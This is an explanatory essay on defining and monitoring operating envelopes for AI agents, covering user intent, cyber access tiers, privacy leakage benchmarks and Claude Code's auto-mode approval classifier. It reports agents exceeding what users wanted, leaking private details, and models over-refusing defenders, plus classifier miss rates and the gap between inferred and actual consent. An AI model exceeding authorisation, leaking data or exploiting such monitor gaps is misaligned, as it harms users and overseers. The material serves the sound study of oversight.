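The invoice agent's envelope also requires the person behind each request to be acting in good faith, so intent is one of its attributes. "Intent" can mean either the task or the purpose. When an employee writes "pay this week's invoices", the task is what the employee wants done, including details such as whether Friday evening's invoices count. The purpose is why the employee wants it done, such as to keep suppliers happy or to pay a friend for paper that was never delivered.

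A monitor may be unable to observe a user's task or purpose. If an employee's instruction is unclear, asking can reveal the task, because the employee usually knows the missing details and is glad to supply them. Asking about the purpose may not help, because a dishonest employee will describe it just as an honest one would.

### What the user wants done

People often leave out of a request what seems obvious to them, so an assistant could reasonably interpret the request in several ways. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that this is a problem even for an assistant that could carry out every interpretation.

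An agent that receives such a request can ask, make an assumption or fail to notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify deep research agents, which search many sources and write long answers. In research, a wrong assumption does little harm if the agent states it, because the user can correct it and ask for a new answer. If the invoice agent states its assumption after paying, the employee can check it but no longer stop the payment.

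Recognising that a request is incomplete and finding out the missing details are separate abilities. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing what agents can do, puts them in different tiers. An agent in the lower tier recognises that "book a flight" is incomplete, and one in the higher tier also finds out the cities, time, airline and ticket class.

*CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to decide when to ask for clarification, then tested it on IN3, a set of instructions, some vague and some complete. The agent asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions. Across both kinds, it judged correctly whether it needed to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first.

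How much an agent gains from receiving the information it asked for depends on what was missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates this gain by comparison with complete versions of the same tasks. Clarifying the goal raised task completion by an estimated 15.4 percentage points, and clarifying the context raised it by 8.0. Clarifying a constraint raised completion by only 1.2 points and compliance with constraints by 4.5.

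An envelope consists of constraints, so the small gain on constraints is a concern. A likely explanation is that an agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while an agent that doesn't know about a limit can break it and finish the job without any sign of a problem. A firm that never wants to pay an invoice twice should write that into the envelope instead of relying on the agent to ask.

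Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks in which an agent could question a simulated user before starting work. Good questions concerned information that affected the result and that a typical user could supply. For example, an accounts clerk can say whether to pay a disputed invoice, but probably not which database field records the dispute. Extra questions wasted the user's effort and could fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

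The harness can also show the employee a list of payees and amounts and wait for approval before it runs the payments. This check does not rely on the model to notice anything. The monitor can read the approval, but it is weak evidence of intent if the employee approves every list by reflex.

### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Companies that fix security flaws in software and criminals who exploit them both have to find the flaws first. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks its model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it, and the word "my" doesn't show which, because anyone can type it.

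*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined which defensive requests language models refuse. It tested whether refusals could be predicted from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the embedding-based predictor ranked the refused one as more likely to be refused about 83 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.827). A keyword-based predictor did so about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

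The models therefore seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to an attack, and defenders have to discuss attacks. For example, someone removing malicious software and someone writing it could both ask "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism is the way the software stays on a computer after a restart.

The researchers conclude that models need to reason about intent and authorisation. That would help when requests are similar but not identical, since the surrounding text may contain clues. When the model's entire input is identical, the provider needs another source of information.

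### Evidence of purpose

The easiest evidence to collect is what users say about themselves. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stated purpose alone unreliable because malicious users can hide their intent. A statement is stronger evidence if lying has consequences. When organisations apply for broader access to OpenAI's cyber models, OpenAI asks how they plan to use that access and requires legal attestations. A criminal can still lie on the application, but has to do so in the name of an organisation that OpenAI can investigate.

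A verified identity makes it easier to trace misuse and to stop a banned user from coming back under another name, but it provides weak evidence about purpose. For example, if an employee asks a firm's agent to pay a friend's false invoice, the firm can tell from the login who made the request, but not that the request is fraudulent.

Account history covers many requests, so it may be more informative than a single request. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, repeated flags from the cyber classifier can lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model. The user then has to verify their identity or wait for the restriction to end. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that access to the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, may be temporarily limited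 during a review.

A user's history of flags records the classifier's guesses, which can be wrong for the same reason repeatedly. If each harmless request had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of three wrong flags in a row would be one in a million. But a malware analyst could get three in a morning, because the same feature of the work triggers the classifier each time. Vaughan notes that developers have reported dozens of false positives on Codex's public issue tracker.

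A conversation can reveal intent that a single request does not, such as a move from studying a flaw to attacking a named company. Attackers can hide their intent by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces, perhaps across several accounts. The content-based framework lists this segmentation and long-running use among the persistent difficulties for refusal policies.

An honest user's conversation can also look more like an attack as it progresses. Attackers broke into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and stole some of its customers' access keys. According to SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean report based on Axios' coverage, leading AI models helped OpenCode investigate at first but began to refuse when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to OpenAI's programme for verified defenders.

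Some providers never receive this evidence. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. It also has less direct information about the user, environment and purpose when a request comes through another company's platform.

### How often a flag is right

As with injected instructions, most flags will be wrong if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 requests are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

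| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, but a flag is still strong evidence because it raises the probability that a request is harmful from 0.1 to 8.7 per cent.

Catching more of the harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100, that share would still be about 9 per cent. To raise it to half, the provider would have to reduce wrong flags from 1 per cent of harmless requests to less than 0.1 per cent.

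Refusing every flagged request turns away 999 honest requests to stop 95 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than about 10.5 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. Helping someone break into a hospital's network easily passes that test, but helping someone write an annoying advertisement doesn't.

Asking for more evidence burdens a harmless user less than a refusal does, so it is justified at a lower probability of harmful intent. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, and nine in ten refusals based on both would be correct. Independence is difficult to achieve because another classifier that reads the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use information other than the text.

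OpenAI expects the mitigations to affect "a very small portion of traffic", according to its developer documentation, *Cyber Safety*. In the example above, the flags affect only 1.1 per cent of traffic, yet 91 per cent of the flags are wrong. The share of traffic affected is therefore a poor measure of how many affected users were honest.

### Verified access in place of purpose

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some restrictions for users who prove their identity. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria", such as the identity checks banks run on customers, to avoid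 deciding arbitrarily who counts as a defender.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the programme with a single prompt that asks for a program to exploit a published flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs an affected version. For a verified user, the same model writes the working exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

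The flag notice suggests that users who think they were flagged by mistake "try rephrasing" their request. That helps an honest user who worded a request badly, but an attacker can follow the same advice.

The next prompt asks the model to test the exploit on a live web address, without establishing who owns it. The standard model refuses even for a verified user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, builds the attack and tests it on a local server. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

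In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for those who test systems by attacking them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model at the time, completed 1.5 per cent of these requests, and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

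Blue makes so little difference here because it removes only the screening around the model, and the model itself was also trained to refuse. OpenAI's test measures the model's willingness to comply and includes no information about who is asking. A model that completes 95 per cent of such requests will do so for anyone who obtains access, so keeping attackers out depends on the access checks.

These checks vary a good deal. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Max Justicz, a start-up founder and security hobbyist, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, and reported it to the software's maintainers. An attacker with a valid licence could have joined in the same way and kept the flaw secret.

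According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have had to protect their accounts with a physical security device since 1 September 2026. This makes it harder for a criminal to use a defender's stolen account, but it has no effect on a dishonest member.

Verified access can still make flags more accurate without revealing anyone's purpose. Suppose that 600 of the 999 wrong flags in the example come from security professionals, who then verify themselves and no longer trigger the classifier. If no attackers get verified, 95 of the remaining 494 flags are right, which raises the share of correct flags from 9 to 19 per cent. Every attacker who gets verified reduces the benefit, and may also gain access to a more capable model.

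Cyber defenders complain that the restrictions still hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many face high refusal rates across the leading models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company of locking people out through "false triggers about cybersecurity" and making them prove their identity to regain access.

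InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints from people in the cybersecurity industry that even verified researchers get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in the article that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, so an attack under controlled conditions is part of the defence.

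Some teams have moved to open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face did so when its security team ran into the leading models' restrictions while investigating a break-in that it later traced to OpenAI's agents. Attackers can also use open-weight models, and can remove their safeguards. A refusal therefore deprives attackers only of what the restricted model can do beyond the best model they can run themselves, while honest users who obey the rules lose all the help they were refused.

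Complaints also reveal a provider's wrong refusals but very little about the attackers it missed. A defender who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, but an attacker who gets an answer does not.

OpenAI has added checks for GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, that do not depend on the user's character. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring of whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and a default requirement that API requests come from approved networks. Some security companies may also use OpenAI's cyber models on behalf of their customers, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* mentions defined testing scopes for these partners.

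A harness can enforce such a scope by comparing each address with a list, as with Anthropic's test network. To verify that an address belongs on the list, a provider could ask the customer to place a code on the server, which only someone who controls the server can do. This requirement would also stop an honest researcher who mistyped the address.

### Estimating age

Providers face a similar problem with age, since a fifteen-year-old can claim to be twenty. In *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account on its consumer plans probably belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the estimate uses the times of day when the person is active, how long the account has existed and the age given at sign-up. ChatGPT then blocks material such as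 graphic violence and sexual roleplay for accounts it classifies as belonging to minors.

The age estimate can change, so an adult's account may move to the teenage version after years of ordinary use. Wrongly classified adults can quickly have the restrictions removed by proving their age, in some cases through the identity-checking company Persona (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

This arrangement works better for age than it would for purpose, because a user's age can be checked against official documents, whereas no document records why someone wants an exploit. However, adults may have to hand over identification to use a chatbot normally. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" that the company considers worthwhile.

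Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers will ask OpenAI to correct the error, but teenagers whom it mistakes for adults have no reason to. OpenAI therefore needs a sample of accounts whose owners' ages it knows to find out how many teenagers the system misses.

### Whether to estimate purpose at all

One view is that a user's purpose should play no part in an operating envelope. The content-based framework favours basing refusals on the technical content of a request, partly because judging by purpose blocks defenders whose work looks suspicious and helps attackers who lie convincingly about their purpose. A rule about content gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same words, whatever purpose they claim.

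A security expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* also puts little faith in judging requests. In his view, restrictions inside the model were never defenders' main means of control, and defenders need to know what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach. Neither requires guessing the user's purpose.

The opposing view also relies on the fact that attackers and defenders can send identical requests. A provider that ignores who is asking and why must either refuse everyone, which blocks the defenders, or answer everyone, which serves the attackers. OpenAI's general model refused nearly all the requests in its advanced test, and the company built two access tiers because some people who make such requests need an answer.

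The strength of this objection depends on the request. If an answer adds little to what is already public, a provider can give it to everyone. If it could contribute to a catastrophe, the provider can refuse everyone, even though a few people have a good reason to ask. Purpose matters for the requests in between, such as one for a working exploit for a flaw that many websites have not yet repaired, and for these the supporters of estimating intent have the better argument.

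The case for estimating a user's purpose from the text of a request is weaker than the case for using observable proxies. Identity checks and limits on permitted targets are such proxies, and they have done the most to let defenders work. A classifier can still help decide when to ask for such evidence, provided that the provider doesn't treat a flag as proof.

The firm that pays invoices can likewise replace "made in good faith" with two conditions that the harness can check: the request comes from an accounts department account, and someone other than the requester has recorded the delivery. An employee who bills for paper that never arrived then needs a colleague to record a false delivery. If the colleague agrees to do so for a share of the money, the payment will pass both checks.

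## Sensitivity of a request

The invoice agent's envelope also forbids it to touch sensitive records. A request can be sensitive because of the data it touches or because of what it does. Reading the colleague's sick note gives the model health data it doesn't need, even though it changes nothing in the firm's systems. Deleting the archive of paid invoices reveals no data, but the firm may be unable to recover the archive. A monitor needs separate attributes for data and actions, because a check on data alone would allow the deletion and a check on actions alone would allow the reading.

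### Labels on records

Many organisations label documents by how widely people may share them, for example as public, internal, confidential or strictly confidential. Usually the author chooses the label, or the document inherits one from its folder. As with an entry on the payee list, the harness can read a label easily, but the label's accuracy depends on the judgement of the person who assigned it.

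Suppose a folder of purchase orders is labeled "internal", and someone saves a sick note there. The label is no longer correct, but the harness still relies on it and passes the note's text to the model without warning.

The firm must choose a default for documents without labels, as ODD writers do for conditions they have not mentioned. If the harness treats unlabelled documents as confidential, the agent cannot open most invoices, because suppliers don't use the firm's labels. If it treats them as harmless, the agent can open an unlabelled sick note. The firm could apply the strict default to its own folders and the lenient one to incoming invoices.

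Software can also guess a label from the content. This works well for data in a fixed format, such as bank account numbers, but less well for sensitive information in ordinary prose, such as an email saying that Tom's treatment is harder than he expected. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on items of this kind. The items leave out words such as "confidential", so an agent must infer from the social context who may know what.

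Labels on single records also don't show what people can learn by combining the records. Suppose the firm's payroll came to 84,000 euros for 20 people in March and 87,900 euros for 21 people in April. Each total may be harmless alone, but if nobody else's pay changed, anyone who has both can work out that the new employee earns 3,900 euros a month.

Labels that travel with data could restrict the result if the agent combined the totals itself, but here the recipient does the subtraction. Staab and colleagues consider such leaks especially hard to catch with a filter on outgoing text, because the text may not contain the protected fact. A harness could record everything it has sent to each recipient, but it cannot observe what the recipient learned elsewhere. Whether the April total reveals a salary is therefore not fully observable.

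### Sensitivity as a property of a flow

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, people share information in settings that each have norms about who may pass it to whom. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, so information is not sensitive in itself. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects a physician to receive but not a bank's loan officer.

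Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or a duty of confidentiality). Changing any of these can change whether the flow is acceptable. In an example from *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an agent finds in John's calendar that he is talking to other companies about a job. The agent should not mention this in an email to John's manager, but mentioning it would be fine if the information came from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

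Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent to email the salary list to the outside accountant, and on another day the agent attaches it to an email for the stationery supplier.

| Term | To the accountant | To the supplier | What the harness can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Employee in accounts | Employee in accounts | The login |
| Recipient | Accountant | Stationery supplier | The address, and a role if the firm's directory lists one |
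| Subject | The firm's staff | The firm's staff | Known for a payroll export, otherwise inferred |
| Type | Salaries | Salaries | Known for a payroll export, otherwise inferred |
| Transmission principle | For the tax return, in confidence | None that would justify it | A contract, if someone has recorded it, but not the actual purpose |

The file has the same label in both cases, so a rule that checks only the label must allow both emails or block both. A rule about flows can separate them by recipient, because the harness can look up the address in the directory. The approved payee list is not enough because the accountant also sends invoices and so is on it, which means the directory must record what each contact does for the firm.

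The transmission principle is much harder to check. The accountant may want the list for the tax return or to tell a friend what the firm pays, and the harness receives the same input either way. As with a user's purpose, the firm can only use proxies, such as whether the list is sent once a month after the payroll run.

A calendar entry or group thread reaches everyone who can open it, so a message may have more than one recipient. In a pilot test by Staab and colleagues, an agent had to schedule a meeting at which someone would lose their job. The agent told that person about a covert investigation and the plan to revoke their logins.

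Someone also has to write the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), researchers have taken them from legislation or from surveys of what people consider appropriate. A firm could write a short list of rules for salaries, health data and bank details, but the list would not cover most of what an agent passes on in an ordinary email.

### Whether agents respect the norms

Language models have been better at judging whether an information flow violates a norm than at following the norm themselves. Shao and colleagues turned 493 norms into stories and then into records of an agent that had gathered information and only had to send the final message. Given these records, GPT-4 correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about whether the flow was acceptable. The correct answer was always "no", however, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-4 leaked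 the information in 26 per cent of the messages it wrote, and still did so in 25 per cent when instructed to protect privacy.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of an online shop, Reddit and the software site GitLab. Each task came with a chat or document that also contained private details irrelevant to the task. One agent, asked to approve a colleague's code change, mentioned someone's upcoming absence in its public comment. Agents leaked private details in 10 to 46 per cent of tasks, depending on the model.

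Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models' answers to questions about privacy overstate how well they behave. But the end-to-end scores in that comparison are identical to the paper's task-completion scores. When the privacy scores are used instead, GPT-4o still answered much better than it behaved, GPT-4 Turbo answered about as well as it behaved, and two Llama models behaved better than they answered.

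Leaks were concentrated in tasks that required long texts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An envelope can therefore limit free text. For example, the reference field of a payment needs only the invoice number, and the harness can enforce that.

Newer models still leak sensitive information when the test is hard enough. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked least, in 32.5 per cent of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework leaked most, in 94.4 per cent. All 12 combinations completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not indicate a low leak rate. The harness also affected the results, as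 Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They seem to protect data that looks sensitive in any setting, as a sensitivity label would, but to miss data that is sensitive only for a particular recipient.

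Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked information, so these rates do not estimate everyday leakage. They also kept only norms that a model judged the same way when playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, which excludes disputed cases.

In five runs of each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0 per cent of tasks. If each run had independently had a 32.5 per cent chance of leaking, it would have leaked at least once on about 86 per cent. The agent therefore tends to leak on the same tasks each time, so a firm can find many of its leaks by testing its routine tasks in advance.

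Leaks add up over a series of different tasks. Staab and colleagues gave six models 986 sequences of about six tasks each, such as arranging a house-sitter over several days. The models handled 68.1 to 89.5 per cent of individual tasks without a leak, but only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of whole sequences. These rates are close to what independent failures would produce, since 0.895 to the sixth power is about 0.51.

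Filtering outgoing messages can reduce leaks, but it can also remove information the recipient needs. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a separate model removed sensitive items from each message without knowing the task. Across three agents, the share of messages that leaked fell from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but the share that contained everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent. Such a filter would probably remove the data the accountant needs from the salary list.

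It worked better to have the agent name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. Leaks then fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent of attempted tasks, and the agents also included more of what the recipient needed. The rate counts only attempted tasks because an agent that refuses everything never leaks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 per cent of all tasks but refused 41.9 per cent, so it leaked in 32.4 per cent of the tasks it attempted (0.188 / (1 − 0.419)).

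In the tests by Staab and colleagues, a general privacy instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had more success with a prompt that listed sensitive categories and gave worked examples, which reduced leaks to between 6 and 18 per cent. Specific prompts may work better because the model has to identify part of the information flow, not just be careful. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and tasks.

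Staab and colleagues get larger gains by having the agent plan each flow and consider what the recipient could deduce before acting, which raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. Their agent can also ask the user when it is unsure, which helps it complete tasks but gives the user more to do.

In all these tests, the researchers had a list of what each recipient should not learn and scored the messages against it, mostly with another language model. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises this reliance on automated judges. Goel and Gurevych had two people check a tenth of their test, and they agreed closely with the automatic scores. A larger difficulty for a firm is the lack of such a list, because a deployed harness has only the norms that the firm has written down.

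### Reversibility and size of harm

How serious an action is depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much harm it does if nobody can. Anthropic combined the two in a 0-to-10 scale when it graded Claude Code sessions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since a person may legitimately want a database emptied.

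For the invoice agent, the amount in the payment call is a good measure of size. A payment is easy to reverse only while it is still in the queue, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Emailing the salary list costs nothing and moves a few kilobytes, so a monitor that measured seriousness in euros would rank it below paying for a box of pens.

The simplest monitor is a fixed table that gives each tool a class, like the twelve classes in the financial profiles. Claude Code relies partly on such a table in auto mode, where it works without asking the user to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, always run. So do edits inside the project folder, because a developer can review them through version control. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a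 classifier unless the user has allowed them with a narrow rule.

The table ranks tools by what they can change, so under it the invoice agent could always read the sick note. A firm that used the table would need a second one that ranks data by sensitivity.

For many calls, the tool's name also doesn't show how serious the call is. Developers use the same command to push code to a team's private repository or to a public one, where it may count as a leak. Another command discards all uncommitted changes, which does no harm if there are none. Anthropic's system now looks up whether the destination is public and whether there is unsaved work, and passes the answers to the classifier. The email tool needs a similar lookup, because it can send the salary list to the accountant or to the supplier.

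*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. A classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of these rules, and human reviewers' labels suggested that the true share was much lower. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern checks.

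### Classifiers that approve actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode because people had stopped reading approval requests. Users accepted 93 per cent of them in Anthropic's first count and 97 per cent in a later one. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans since August 2026.

The classifier is itself a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged items.

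The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but it raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

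| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Anthropic, attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Stress test in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

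In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. The classifier could determine from the command how serious the action was, but had to infer the user's consent from a vague request.

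The stress test that BestHub summarises focused on this weakness. Its 128 requests covered tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job, and varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules had already let them through. The classifier approved the other 64. Another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions counted as dangerous, and a stricter judge would find more misses. The 81 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that the result depends heavily on how vague the requests are.

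Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. It replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. After more than 50 requests, the testers' refusal rate fell to about 5 per cent. They worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own work may read requests more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

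Some actions need no estimate of consent. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation, which the classifier should never approve, whatever the user asks. The firm can similarly block payroll exports in the ordinary email tool and give the agent a separate tool that has no recipient field and sends the list to the accountant's stored address. The agent then cannot send that file to the supplier, however it interprets the request. An employee could still type a few salaries into an ordinary email, and the firm would need a classifier or a colleague to check the draft for them.

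## Whether unobservable attributes belong in an envelope

Three of the five conditions in the invoice agent's envelope depend on facts that its monitor cannot reliably check before a payment: whether the source is reliable, whether the request is in good faith, and whether a document is sensitive. The firm could delete these conditions because it cannot enforce them, or keep them because the agent is safe only when they hold. The right choice depends on what the firm uses the envelope for.

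### The case for leaving them out

The argument for excluding unobservable attributes is that the monitor cannot enforce them. An envelope is meant to stop the agent from acting outside it, so the monitor has to detect when a condition no longer holds. If an attribute is unobservable, the monitor receives the same input whether the condition holds or not, so the condition cannot trigger a stop. Listing the condition therefore adds no protection, and a manager who reads "reliable sources only" may relax other checks in the belief that the software enforces it.

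*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The manufacturer must show that the truck measures the snowfall correctly, recognises heavy snow as an exit from its ODD, and then carries out a manoeuvre that brings it to a safe stop. The safe stop depends on detection, because a truck that misses the snow never begins the manoeuvre.

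*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends a limit like Schneider's to gates that check each of an agent's actions before it runs. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly only if it can work out, from past actions and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, whether the next action would break the rule. Whether a supplier is honest is not one of those facts unless someone provides it.

Vague wording is a further difficulty because, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), guarantees require rules in a formal language. The paper adds that these rules usually cover a defined set of actions, whereas agents combine tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Recent systems enforce formal rules well, but their guarantees hold only if the rules are correct. A harness that perfectly enforces "pay only listed suppliers" will still pay a dishonest supplier on the list.

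The argument goes too far in assuming that a limit works only by triggering a stop. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project on automated vehicle safety, describes four ways to keep a vehicle inside its ODD. Engineers can guarantee some conditions by design, such as a maximum speed of 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle can check others before it accepts a trip. Some conditions are static, and the rest require sensors during the drive. Similarly, a payment tool that can send only euros keeps the invoice agent to one currency without a currency monitor.

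The worry about false assurance is reasonable, but it is a better reason to delete a misleading sentence than to delete the condition itself. Removing Tesla's warning about unsuitable roads would not have made those roads safer, even though drivers used Autopilot on them despite the warning.

### The case for keeping them

Every safety claim depends on conditions. A firm might be able to support the claim "if the supplier's mailbox is secure, the agent pays the right person". Dropping the condition makes the claim broader without adding evidence for it or making it less likely that a criminal has hijacked the mailbox.

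Bensalem and colleagues state that once their care-home robot acts outside its design domain, all the guarantees that rely on that domain lapse, even if the robot could physically carry on. For example, a robot may be able to move through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital's rules forbid it.

Hawkins recommends that an ODD define every condition that might affect safety, because developers may otherwise overlook some of them when they assess the vehicle. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026) also uses the ODD to support the models and assumptions behind its safety argument.

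Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe traffic as an open world in which almost anything can happen. Engineers who write an ODD try to turn it into a closed world by stating assumptions about what the car will encounter. They can reduce the risk by choosing a narrower ODD, but some of their assumptions may still be false, so the ODD's boundaries are uncertain.

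Nolte and colleagues conclude that uncertain boundaries increase the need for monitoring. The car should estimate how close it is to a limit and how likely it is to cross it. This works for visibility, which a car can measure, though imperfectly. But monitoring the same email more closely reveals little about whether its sender is honest, so the firm needs another source of information.

Requiring exact, detectable conditions would also work poorly for AI systems. Dario and colleagues point out that developers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain and a model can learn from examples. An envelope limited to what engineers can specify and detect would omit much of what makes such a system's work difficult.

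However, operators can abuse the freedom to list assumptions. If the envelope requires honest suppliers, the firm that sells the agent could classify every fraud as outside the envelope and claim that the agent has never failed inside it. The list could also grow without end, for example by adding honest bank clerks to honest suppliers. Each assumption should therefore have a named person responsible for it and a plan for when it turns out to be false.

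### Three uses of an operating domain

The two arguments mostly concern different uses of the same document. Vehicle makers use an ODD to decide when the system may run, to define what to test, and to tell users and regulators what the system can do.

| Use | Question it answers | Does the monitor have to observe the attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime gate | May this payment go ahead now? | Yes |
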